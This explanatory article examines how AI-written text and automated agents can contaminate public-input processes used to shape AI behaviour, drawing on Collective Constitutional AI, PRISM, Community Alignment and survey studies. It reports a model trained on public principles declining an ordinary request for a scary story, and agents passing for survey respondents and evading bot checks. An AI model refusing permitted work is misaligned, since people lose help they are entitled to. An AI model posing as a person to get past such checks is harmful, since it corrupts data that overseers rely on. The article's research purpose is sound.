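# AI-written responses in public-input processes on how AI should behave

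## How public input is collected and used to shape AI systems

A public-input process collects views or preferences from many people to help shape how an AI system behaves. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, have run such processes, as have academic groups. The organisers recruit a varied set of people, ask them which rules a model should follow or which of several answers they prefer, and use the results in the model's training or in the document that guides it. These processes depend on each contribution coming from the person it represents. Organisers can no longer assume this, because language models can now draft contributions and automated agents built on them can fill in a whole questionnaire.

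### How human feedback trains a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In that state it can continue almost any passage, but it has no settled tendency to be helpful or polite. Developers add that afterwards, and the standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid annotators see two or more answers to the same question and mark the better one. The developers collect these choices in a preference dataset, a record of which model answers people preferred, and fit a second model to it. This reward model gives every answer a score, *r*. A common basis for the fit is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s that turns pairwise contests into ratings:

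P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The fitting procedure searches for the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. The formula scores A about 0.4 higher than B, and training for high scores pushes the model towards A for everybody, including the 40% who prefer B. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) warns more generally that training on aggregated preferences may build a single consensus value system into the model. It also matters who the annotators are. The "human preferences" are their judgements, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, and project managers or clients often decide which values the annotators should favour.

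Anthropic's variant, Constitutional AI, gives part of the annotators' work to a model with a constitution, a written list of principles for training or instructing a language model. The model criticises and rewrites its own drafts using these principles. A model then compares pairs of answers under an instruction such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and its choices replace human ones, although people still supply the comparisons for helpfulness. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a list of principles much more easily than a mass of opaque choices by crowdworkers. A single principle can also affect every comparison it applies to, whereas an annotator's choice is only one among thousands.

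Anthropic and OpenAI both now publish a document of this kind. Anthropic describes its constitution as a crucial part of training, and Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that its uses include creating synthetic training data and ranking responses. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour.

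### Why developers ask the public

Without public input, a small number of employees choose the rules for everyone who uses the model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) cite research finding that the values models expressed matched those of only a limited part of society, and they add that the people most affected by a harm are well placed to recognise it. They also draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that developers should look for principles that people widely hold to be fair, through a procedure that gives no party an arbitrary advantage, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it in. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) likewise starts from the premise that no one person or institution should define ideal behaviour for all, and OpenAI has since listed this work among the public feedback mechanisms it is investing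 in.

Researchers use the term pluralistic alignment for the broader aim of building AI systems that serve people with different values, rather than one assumed set of values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three forms. If asked whether a city should ban cars from its centre, an Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, a steerable model argues faithfully from whichever perspective the user requests, and a distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a target population would. The third form requires accurate data on how common each view is, so it is probably the most vulnerable to false respondents.

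Organisers usually want to claim that the outcome is representative, meaning that the views collected closely match those of the population they are meant to represent. Many also hope the outcome will have democratic legitimacy, which a decision has when it comes from a fair process that gave those affected an equal say. Theorists disagree about what fairness requires.

### From one person's answer to a model's behaviour

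Ovadya (2023), in *‘Generative CI’ through Collective Response Systems*, divides the process into responding, evaluating and distilling. People write answers and judge one another's, and the system condenses the judgements into a result. Ovadya also allows generative models to suggest answers, which the system treats like anyone else's, potentially with a flag showing their source. AI-written material submitted by participants has no such flag and can enter the process at several points.

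Huang and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project that gathered public input on how AI should behave, including statements such as "AI should be respectful". The survey company PureSpectrum supplied 1,002 US adults, balanced by age, gender, income and geography. This kind of recruitment commonly draws on an online panel, a pool of registered people whom a company supplies, for pay, to surveys and tasks. AI can enter at this stage if an AI agent runs a panel account or if the account's owner plans to have one do the work. The researchers then screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI by asking whether they had read news about it or discussed it with family and friends. They used this filter because pilots without it produced poor data, but a language model would easily pass it.

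The researchers then used Polis, an online platform where participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on those of others. They supplied 21 seed statements as examples and required each participant to vote 30 times before adding a statement. The group produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Free text is the easiest place for a participant to paste in a chatbot's words. AI agents can also cast votes, which contain no text to inspect for signs of AI use.

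The researchers cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse, irrelevant proposals and lines too badly phrased to understand, though they fixed clumsy wording where they could. Moderation rules like these are more likely to remove careless human writing than fluent AI-written text.

To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers sorted voters into opinion groups by their voting patterns, which gave two groups, and computed a "group-aware consensus" for each statement:

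GAC(s) = the product, over all groups g, of P(agree | g, s)

Here P(agree | g, s) is the estimated chance that a random member of group g agrees with statement s. Multiplying these chances keeps a large group from overruling a small one, because strong dissent in either group lowers the product. A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, which would have just missed the cutoff of 0.723. The cutoff fell there because the researchers stopped at 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. Near the cutoff, a few votes from AI agents could decide whether a principle is included.

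The researchers merged overlapping statements by hand so that an idea submitted by many people would not be counted many times. This reduces the effect of AI-written text repeating stock ideas, but it does not address votes. They then rewrote each statement as an instruction, changing "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful", and trained a model on the list. Little of an author's wording may remain after these changes, so any check on who wrote a statement has to happen before them.

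For its collective alignment study, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who read prompts on contested subjects, ranked four candidate answers to each and explained their rankings. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a further step, in which participants rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer from −10 to +10 and could write and rate their own. Language models had generated the prompts and candidate answers, and language-model classifiers later removed criteria that were unclear, contradictory or off the subject. Models also helped to merge the remaining criteria into a list of up to four per prompt. The organisers documented their use of AI, and outsiders can examine it. If a participant also asks a chatbot for the ranking, the explanation or the extra criterion, nobody documents that use.

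Criteria that participants wrote in received less peer review, because other participants never saw them and only their author rated them. In the full dataset, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion that one person wrote and rated +10 weighs as much as one that sixteen people rated +5 on average. A single entry can less easily influence the short list, which merges similar criteria and keeps only compatible ones with high ratings.

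OpenAI then compared the participants' rankings with those of a model that applied the Model Spec, and looked for changes to the Spec that would close the gaps. In one version, a reasoning model proposed and tested the changes; in another, a researcher proposed them. Staff reviewed the proposals, adopted some, and deferred or rejected others. OpenAI conceded that a process with many automated parts may not offer enough legitimacy, because people find those parts harder to interpret. Ordinary preference training has no such review of rules. People's judgements of model answers, such as those collected from several countries in the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets, can be used directly to fit a reward model.

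Developers can also consult the public after drafting the principles. The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss language model, wrote an eleven-article Swiss AI Charter and then surveyed Swiss residents on whether they agreed with it, according to *Apertus* (2025). A model acting as judge applied the charter in training. Such a survey gives respondents little room to introduce new ideas, AI-written or otherwise, but an AI agent answering it could still inflate or depress the level of agreement.

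### Forms of AI involvement

People who worry about "AI in surveys" often mean different things, and Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that the literature conflates three of them. The first is the AI-assisted response, in which a real participant submits an answer that a language model has written or reworked, in whole or in part. The other two are agent-completed responses, in which an automated agent fills in the questionnaire or task in place of a person. Either a person gives the agent a link to a single survey, or the agent operates inside a panel with no person involved. An agent in a panel must also build a believable account history, pass device checks and avoid the patterns that reveal coordinated accounts, and showing that an agent can complete a survey does not show that it can do all this.

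They have a stake in this. One of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies online participants, and another used to advise it. The journal *PNAS* also rejected the piece before they published it themselves. The distinction holds up regardless of who drew it, but for a project that surveys 1,000 people once, the simpler agent may be enough of a concern. A panel member with a real identity and a clean record can give it the survey link, and an identity check won't detect it. How common agents are is still disputed. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a Prolific-funded study that flagged under 1% of some 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from a thirteenth.

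Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, describe three categories of LLM pollution. The first two differ in how much of the task the participant hands over to AI. In partial mediation, the participant uses AI for parts of the task, such as translation, wording or ideas. In full delegation, an agent reads the pages, clicks through the consent form and answers everything, perhaps returning control to the participant when a test for bots appears. They see these two as a continuum with no clear cutoff. The third category, spillover, covers people who change their behaviour because of AI even though it is not present in the study. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 article in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, uses the same three categories.

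Neither scheme has a separate category for mass submission, where one organiser produces many contributions and presents them as the views of separate people. Both schemes grew out of studies with recruited participants, and mass submission is mainly a problem for open consultations, where anyone may write in. Organised letter-writing is far older than language models, but a model can word every letter differently. A project with a paid panel is less exposed to mass submission than one with an open feedback form, and OpenAI says it also uses such forms.

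| Form | Rothschild and colleagues | Rilla and colleagues | Does the person's own judgement get through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted response | LLM-assisted responding | Partial mediation | Often, depending on how much the model supplied |
| Agent-completed response, from a link | Simple agentic completion | Full delegation | Only if the person gave the agent their views |
| Agent-completed response, from a panel identity | Ecosystem-embedded completion | Full delegation | No, there is no such person |
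| Mass submission | No category | No separate category | Only if the named people agreed to the text |
| Unaided answer that repeats a chatbot's views | No category | Residual spillover | Yes, though a model helped to form it |

The contamination rate of a public-input process is the share of contributions that do not express the judgement of the person they are credited to. Someone with no opinion who pastes in a chatbot's answer adds to this rate, while someone with a firm opinion who only wants help with the grammar does not, though the two texts may look the same. Even assistance that does not raise the rate can cause homogenisation, the loss of variety when the same or similar models write many of the answers.

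Earlier contact with a language model can influence answers that people write without one. Rilla and colleagues call this carry-over into later behaviour residual spillover, and they cite findings that AI-suggested wording changes people's language beyond the moment of use and that spoken language has changed since ChatGPT appeared. Someone who came to share a chatbot's view after discussing a question with it, and later types that view unaided, is expressing a real judgement. No bot check could detect the influence, and excluding the answer would be odd because people also pick up opinions from newspapers and relatives. But if the answer is used to train the next model, that model learns partly from its predecessor. The 2026 taxonomy article considers when researchers should stop treating AI mediation as contamination and accept it as part of how people now respond. It concludes that researchers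 have to specify what each study is meant to measure, though few surveys about AI values have had reason to do so.

AI can also take part openly. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had an agent interview each participant and then argue for that person in a discussion with other agents over an AI safety budget. The 746 participants knew about this arrangement and rated it 6.9 on average on a ten-point scale, compared with 7.6 for joining the discussion themselves and 6.1 for a single AI system that interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. An agent can convey a person's judgement well, but people represented this way may not have equal influence. In a separate experiment with simulated people, agents instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less pulled the budget further towards their own side.

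## What three alignment projects recorded about their participants

Three projects that asked people how AI should behave have published their methods in detail. Huang and colleagues describe Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes live conversations in which people from many countries rated the answers of 21 language models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a larger preference dataset from Meta.

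None of these teams measured how much of their data was written by AI. Kirk and colleagues looked for AI-written text in a small sample and found none. Zhang and colleagues removed annotators they suspected of using AI but don't say how many. Huang and colleagues don't report checking for it.

| | Collective Constitutional AI | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 2023 | November to December 2023 | April to May and September to October 2025 |
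| Participants | 1,002 US adults | 1,500 people, born in 75 countries | 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Recruited through | PureSpectrum | Prolific | A data-labelling company |
| What people wrote | Proposed rules | Self-descriptions, instructions for an AI, prompts, feedback | Prompts and explanations of choices |
| What people judged | Each other's rules (38,252 votes) | Model answers (68,371 scores) | Model answers (233,319 comparisons) |

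### A public constitution with no reported authorship check

Because Huang and colleagues had to rely on PureSpectrum's demographic tools, the company could not balance the Collective Constitutional AI sample by race. They call the sample representative in their paper, while Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes it as "roughly representative". The researchers also say they tried not to present the participants' views as the will of the whole US public.

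To pass the screening, people had to tick generative AI or ChatGPT both in a list of topics they had discussed in the past month and in a list of news they had read in the past four months. In the project's October 2023 announcement, Huang and colleagues quote a confused statement from a pilot without this filter. The statement begins "The first time you have a chance at the top is the second one" and reads as if somebody kept tapping the suggestions on a phone keyboard, though nobody recorded how it was produced.

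The filter admitted only people who said they had read about ChatGPT and talked about it within the last few months, so nearly every participant must have known of a tool that could write a rule for them. The researchers assumed that the filter would not bias the sample too much, since a Pew survey had found that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the filter required much more than having heard of ChatGPT.

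Participants saw the invitation "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", along with instructions, answers to common questions and a contact form. In the instructions, the researchers explained that the rules would help train a chatbot and that they wanted it to behave in line with the public's values. The project collected no names and identified people only by a random ID, which protected their privacy but makes it hard to ask anyone how they wrote a statement.

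In the announcement, Huang and colleagues say they removed "invalid participants and comments" from the data. They don't explain there or in the later paper what made a participant invalid or how many there were. They report 38,252 votes and an average of 34 per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people would average 38. An average of 34 would fit about 1,125 voters, so the total may include votes from about 120 people whom the researchers later removed. Someone may also have mistakenly divided the votes by the 1,127 statements instead of by the number of people, which would give the same average.

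The researchers report no check on AI authorship in either account. They don't mention asking participants to avoid chatbots, running a detector or reading a sample for signs of machine writing. They may have checked without reporting it, and they have published their code and the data from before and after cleaning, so outsiders can look for themselves. A detector probably wouldn't help much, though, because many of the statements are about as short as "AI should be accessible for people with disabilities". Kirk and colleagues, who did use a detector on PRISM, recorded its scores only for texts of more than 50 words.

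The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements on its own. The statements it rejected included rules that a constitution could not implement, such as one saying the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to report anything. None of the published criteria concerned who or what had written a statement.

Huang and colleagues come closest to addressing authorship when they remark that the public's principles appear to be largely "self-generated". They meant that the principles did not come from existing publications, whereas Anthropic's own constitution borrows from sources such as the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A principle that a participant had taken from a chatbot would also look self-generated in this sense. Huang and colleagues name one exception, a principle based on the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Voters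 liked it enough to put it in the final list.

The wording of some responses suggests that people wrote them. One participant offered "So should always present all side of a situation", and others wanted the AI to feel no jealousy towards humans or to be the least scary. A 2023 chatbot would be unlikely to write any of these unprompted. But wording is useful evidence only when a response is clumsy or odd. A chatbot or a person could have written "The AI should inspire robust peaceful dialogue", and nobody can now tell which did.

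The researchers wrote 21 seed statements themselves, which help show how much authorship matters when real people vote on the statements. Seven drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues thought the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference, because mainly the first few voters would have seen them instead of participants' statements. But comparing the seeds with the final constitution shows that it includes at least nine of them, either nearly word for word or merged with participants' statements. One is "The AI should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty."

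This shows that well-formed statements from outside the sample can do well in the vote, and AI-written ones presumably can too. It doesn't show that the seeds distorted anything, since participants might have proposed the same ideas anyway and many people agreed with them. If the voters are people giving their own views, they have at least endorsed the result. But the project's reports contain even less about the votes than about the statements.

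### What the public rules did to the model

The final constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own. The researchers estimated that the two lists shared about half their concepts. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described behaviour to encourage more often than behaviour to avoid. The failed proposals included "AI should be an ordained minister", which few people supported. A rule putting the common good above individual rights and a rule doing the opposite also failed, because the two opinion groups disagreed about them.

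In the announcement, Huang and colleagues say they debated whether to remove duplicate statements, since keeping them might have preserved majority opinion better. They removed the duplicates partly because they did not know how a long, repetitive list would affect training.

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The public model used the public's list, and the Standard model used Anthropic's. Both were about the size of Claude Instant, a smaller and faster version of Claude. They scored about the same on a broad test of knowledge and language (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the Standard) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias than the Standard in all nine categories. The improvement was larger for disability, which the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain.

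Huang and colleagues also compared both models' answers to opinion polls with those of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. For every group, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar than the other model's. The researchers suspect that a model trained to be impartial more often refuses to give an opinion, and people with strong political views can still want that from a chatbot.

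Paid raters from the crowdwork company Surge AI also compared the models in conversation. Their ratings showed no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the Standard model scored 22 points and the public model 0, with margins of error of about 9 points either way, a difference the paper describes as only just statistically significant. The earlier announcement had reported no significant difference on either measure. The researchers mention no check on AI use among these raters either.

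An anecdote is the clearest sign that an individual rule can matter. The public's list includes "Choose the response that is least scary", and Anthropic's list has nothing like it. When the researchers asked both models for a very scary story about death, the Standard model began one about a woman alone in her house at night, while the public model apologised and declined. The researchers selected such examples to show differences, and they had no direct measure of how faithfully a model followed its principles. Still, a short statement from perhaps one participant seems to have caused the refusal, and it would have had the same effect if a chatbot had written it.

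Huang and colleagues and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) don't report that Anthropic released the model trained on the public constitution. It is also unclear from their accounts whether Anthropic later adopted some of the constitution's principles for a deployed version of Claude. When Huang and colleagues announced the results, they wrote that Claude relied on a constitution curated by Anthropic's employees. They had trained the smaller models to save time and computing power, and CIP presented the collaboration as a pilot.

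### No AI-written text in a sample of 100

PRISM asked much more of its participants, who were paid £9 an hour for about 70 minutes to fill in a survey and then have up to six conversations with language models. The survey asked them to describe their values and to write instructions for how an AI should behave, which the researchers liken to a constitution. In each conversation, participants wrote an opening prompt, scored up to four answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", continued with the model they had scored highest, and then commented on the whole conversation. Most participants (84%) had already used a language model, directly or inside another product.

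Kirk and colleagues told participants that the research needed human writing, appealed to their integrity, and warned them that they would not be paid if they used a language model. They installed no technical barrier to AI use and did not directly test for it during the study. The warning about pay might have deterred some people, but it also gave anyone who ignored it a good reason not to admit it.

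Afterwards the researchers audited 100 texts drawn at random, 25 each of the self-descriptions, the instructions for an AI, the opening prompts and the closing comments. One author read all 100 and judged that a model had written none of them. The researchers also checked the 46 texts of more than 50 words with an AI-text detector made by the company Sapling, which gave 35 of them (76%) a probability of 1% or less of being AI-generated. A second author read the other 11 and agreed that people had written them.

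The strength of the evidence therefore varies across the 100 texts. For 35, a human reader and a detector agreed. For 11, two authors agreed, whatever the detector's score. The remaining 54 were too short for the detector, so one author judged them alone. One of the longer texts shows why the readers didn't rely only on the detector. It was a comment about dinner suggestions, pointing out that "Not everything is US based", and the detector put the chance of AI authorship at 88.1%. Both readers felt strongly that a person had written it, and they were probably right.

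Finding nothing in 100 texts doesn't mean that there was nothing to find. Suppose that a share *p* of all the texts came from a model and that the reader recognises every one. The chance of a clean sample is then:

P(none found in 100) = (1 − p)^100

If models wrote 1% of the texts, the audit would still find none 37% of the time, so it can't rule out a rate of 1%. That chance falls to 5% if models wrote 2.95%. If the reader missed nothing, the audit therefore shows with 95% confidence that models wrote no more than about 3% of the texts.

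Readers miss some AI-written texts. If the reader recognises only a share *s* of them, the formula becomes (1 − s × p)^100, and the upper bound rises to 2.95% divided by *s*. The bound is 5.9% if the reader misses half, and almost 15% if the reader misses four in five. Kirk and colleagues do not estimate how much their readers missed. They could have done so by adding texts they had generated themselves, but the sample contained only texts from participants.

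The bound also covers all four kinds of text together, though people have more reason to use a chatbot for some than for others. Opening prompts averaged 13 words, so there was little reason to delegate them. Writing a few sentences of instructions for an AI takes more thought, and these instructions are the closest of the four to what a public-input process collects, but the audit covered only 25 of them. Finding no AI-written texts among those 25 gives an upper bound of about 11% even if the reader catches every AI-written text, and about 23% if the reader misses half.

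The share of texts written by AI can also differ from the share of participants who used it. Someone who followed the instructions would have written 14 texts of the kinds in the audit. If models wrote 3% of all such texts, it could be that 3% of participants used a model for every text. But if the AI-written texts were spread at random across participants, about a third of participants would have used a model at least once. The real pattern is probably somewhere in between.

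PRISM's scores are its most valuable content for training, but an audit of participants' writing can't detect whether a chatbot chose them. A participant who pasted the four answers into a chatbot and asked which was best would have left only a slider position as evidence. Because the dataset links each score to the person's country, age, religion and other details, the chatbot's preference would be recorded as that of, say, an older woman in Chile. This matters most in small groups. The US and UK samples had at least 300 people each, but PRISM's 33 other national studies had roughly 900 places between them, or about 27 per country. Three people who delegated their scoring would make up a ninth of a group that size.

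Kirk and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the audit, including the detector's apparent mistake. The audit is fairly good evidence that people wrote most of PRISM's text. But they collected the data about a year after ChatGPT came out, and a sample written mostly by people then is weak evidence of how a panel would behave today.

### Attention tests and suspected AI use

Community Alignment had more resources for quality control. Zhang and colleagues hired annotators through a data-labelling company at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Each annotator compared four answers at a time, to both ready-made prompts and their own. The company and the researchers checked the work in a training phase and again in the main collection, and removed more than 350 people who failed several checks.

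The training phase consisted of ten tasks. Some were attention tests in which only one of the four answers was relevant to the question. For example, if the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project, the other answers might offer a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Anyone who failed two tests had to leave. The researchers divided annotators into queues of 500 people from one country and language, and a queue could not move on until its annotators had passed at least 85% of their tests.

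These tests catch people who click without reading, but not language models, which would pass them easily. They may not have caught many careless people either. The tests made up 9.4% of the training tasks, or slightly less than one per person, so few annotators could have failed twice during training.

The other check was of the explanations that annotators had to give for their choices. Trained auditors rated a random sample as high, medium or low quality, and a queue could proceed only if at least 85% of the sample was of medium or high quality. The auditors were looking for care and detail, and a chatbot can supply both. A fluent paragraph that the annotator had never thought about would probably score better than a vague human sentence such as "B was nicer". Rating quality this way might even encourage people to get help with their writing.

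One rule did target AI-written text. During the main collection, annotators explained 28% of their choices, and auditors removed people for repeated poor explanations or for "active adversarial behavior", which included copying and pasting feedback and the suspected use of AI tools to write responses. Zhang and colleagues do not explain what made an auditor suspicious or give a separate figure for these removals, so it is unclear how many people the rule caught or missed. The rule also applied only to explanations, so it did not cover most of the comparisons in the dataset.

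The annotators' instructions were less direct than PRISM's. The full text, which Zhang and colleagues reproduce, never mentions AI tools. Annotators were to rely solely on their own opinions and not let social media trends, news articles or other sources influence them. Those other sources presumably include chatbots, but annotators had to infer this.

A language requirement may also have pushed some people towards AI. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, but every annotator had to explain their choices in English so that the company could audit them. The company screened annotators for some knowledge of English, but an Italian who had just compared four Italian answers would still have an obvious reason to use a translation tool or a chatbot for the explanation. The result might still faithfully express that person's own judgement. Removing people for AI-sounding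 English could therefore exclude some honest participants, perhaps starting with those whose English is weakest.

The best evidence that some annotators were real came from technical support calls. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that many needed live help by video. Such a call is much stronger evidence than an attention test that a person is taking part, although it can't show who makes the choices after the call ends. The technical trouble also made older people harder to keep in the study. They made up only 12% of the US annotators and 8% of the French ones, and the researchers ran a second wave of recruitment to reach groups that the first had missed. The researchers then selected a subset of 2,215 people whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly matched their targets. This corrected some of the imbalance but didn't show whether those people had answered for themselves.

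Unlike respondents to a one-off survey, each annotator could complete many conversations. Half completed at least 26, and one completed 249. If the busiest annotators were also the most likely to use AI to save time, AI would have affected a larger share of comparisons than of annotators. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether they checked for this, but the dataset groups choices by annotator, so other researchers could.

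### When models write the options

Language models can influence a preference dataset even if every participant is a person working alone. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment chose among answers that models had written, and Zhang and colleagues argue that such answers are too similar, which they call an algorithmic monoculture. Their evidence comes from a separate study of 15,000 people whom the polling company YouGov recruited in the same five countries, not from the Community Alignment annotators.

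The study used 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans. Most of the analysis concerned two scales from international research on values. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, family and authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which put individual autonomy first. For each request, participants chose from four answers. The researchers had selected three to represent the two ends of a scale and a balanced position, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Meta's model Llama 3.3. Each person made 20 such choices, which the researchers averaged into a score on each scale.

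People's scores varied widely in every country. The researchers put the same requests to 21 language models and had another model, GPT-4o, score the answers. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of individual human scores fell within the models' range. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

This is a problem for preference training because a dataset records only choices among the answers offered. Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a bereavement and would like it to mention their faith. If all four answers are secular, they can only choose the one they dislike least, and the reward model will be trained to treat it as their preference. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model produced four answers in the usual way, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the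 time, on average across models.

They also tested how well training could recover an annotator's preferences from such sets. They had the GPT-4o judge always choose the most traditional answer available to prompts from PRISM, as an annotator with firm traditional views might. They then trained Llama models on those choices and checked how often the trained model gave a more traditional answer than the original. A result of 50% would mean that training had changed nothing. One common training method brought the larger Llama model to only 53% with PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, but to 82% with answers that differed more in their values. No human participants made these choices, so careless or dishonest annotators can't explain the difference.

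To get more varied answers, the researchers asked one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". Sixty percent of these sets included a traditional answer, and one model with this instruction produced better training data than 21 models without it. Community Alignment uses the same technique.

In the YouGov results, participants chose the ordinary Llama answer 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, when picking at random would give 25%. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices from the main analysis because the Llama answer usually fell on the secular or self-expression side, which gave that side two of the four options. But the exclusion also hides how popular the typical model answer was. People may have liked its values, or they may have liked its style and hardly noticed the values. When the researchers put these choices back, the scores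 shifted towards self-expression, though a substantial number of people in each country still leaned the other way. The finding that models offer too narrow a range therefore seems sound, but the 41% figure probably understates how many people are content with what models offer.

The finding applies less to Collective Constitutional AI, where participants could add rules they thought were missing, but this also makes undisclosed AI writing a bigger concern there. Community Alignment disclosed that a Llama model wrote all the candidate answers and the first drafts of the ready-made prompts. Annotators who wanted something missing from Llama's answers could ask for it in a later prompt or mention it in an explanation, but they still had to choose one of the four answers.

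## Measured use of AI by people answering surveys and crowd tasks

The audit of 100 PRISM texts is the only published count of AI-written text from the three alignment projects. Researchers have measured AI use far more often in academic surveys and paid online tasks, none of which belonged to a public-input process. Most of these studies recruited people on Prolific, as PRISM did, or on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for small online jobs. These studies give some idea of what an alignment project should expect.

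### An early estimate from a summarising task

In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of AI use among crowd workers. Around 1 June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release, they paid MTurk workers $1 each to condense a medical paper's abstract to about 100 words. They received 46 different summaries from 44 workers, and a script in the web page recorded what the workers typed and pasted.

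GPTZero, a ready-made detector, identified only six of ten summaries that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT, so they trained their own classifier to estimate how likely a text is to be machine-written. The human-written examples were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries from a study published in 2019. For the machine-written examples, they collected 320 summaries by giving ChatGPT the same instructions as the workers. The classifier labelled 97% of test texts correctly, even when the relevant abstract was not in its training data.

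The classifier gave 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) a probability above 50% of being machine-written, and 15 (33%) a probability above 98%. The published estimate of 33–46% comes from these two cut-offs. Because the sample is small, the sampling uncertainty is wider than that range, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures together run from 20% to 61%.

The keystroke records served only to check the classifier afterwards, although the paper describes the estimate as a combination of the two. Five workers had typed their whole summary in the box, and the classifier labelled all five as human. The other 41 summaries involved pasting, which is weak evidence of AI use because many workers had pasted pieces of the abstract. The researchers therefore measured the longest passage that each summary shared with the original, since pasted text that shares almost nothing with the abstract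 probably came from a chatbot. Thirteen summaries had an overlap below 10%, and the classifier had marked ten of them as synthetic. The check is sensible but small. A classifier that wrongly flagged a third of human summaries would still have a 13% chance of labelling all five typed ones as human.

Veselovsky and colleagues chose summarising partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. The page contains everything the chatbot needs, the instructions work unchanged as a prompt, and any competent summary is acceptable. Only the respondent knows the answer to an opinion question, and one sentence is often enough, so a chatbot saves less work. The researchers said it was unclear whether their estimate would apply to tasks that suit a language model less well.

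### How many survey participants use AI

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) report in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* that 34% of survey participants said they had used a language model to help with open-ended questions. According to Zulkey (2024), in an article for Stanford's business school titled *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, the study's sample was about 800 people on Prolific, 40% of whom had taken at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours. The researchers promised participants that admitting AI use would not affect their eligibility for future studies. About a quarter said they sometimes used AI, and fewer than 10% said they used it very often.

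People most often said they used AI because they needed help expressing their thoughts. Many also used it when they found the instructions unclear. Those who never used it tended to have moral reasons and saw it as a kind of cheating.

The 34% is the share of people who use AI, so the share of answers with AI help could be much lower. Suppose the quarter who sometimes use AI do so in one survey out of five, and another 9% do so in half of theirs. AI would then have helped with fewer than one answer in ten.

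*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* covers three studies that recorded the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. The researchers flagged anyone who had pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, then compared each flagged answer with its keystrokes by hand. About 9% of participants had submitted something they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter this.

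Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey on drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use if a participant admitted it, pasted at least once per open question, or both copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere. These rules flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk. Each group had only about 50 people, so the Prolific rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%, but sampling error can't explain the gap between the platforms. On MTurk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some of them were working together.

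The Prolific figures are more relevant to alignment projects, since none of the three recruited on MTurk. But only one used Prolific, and none of these studies tested PureSpectrum or a data-labelling company.

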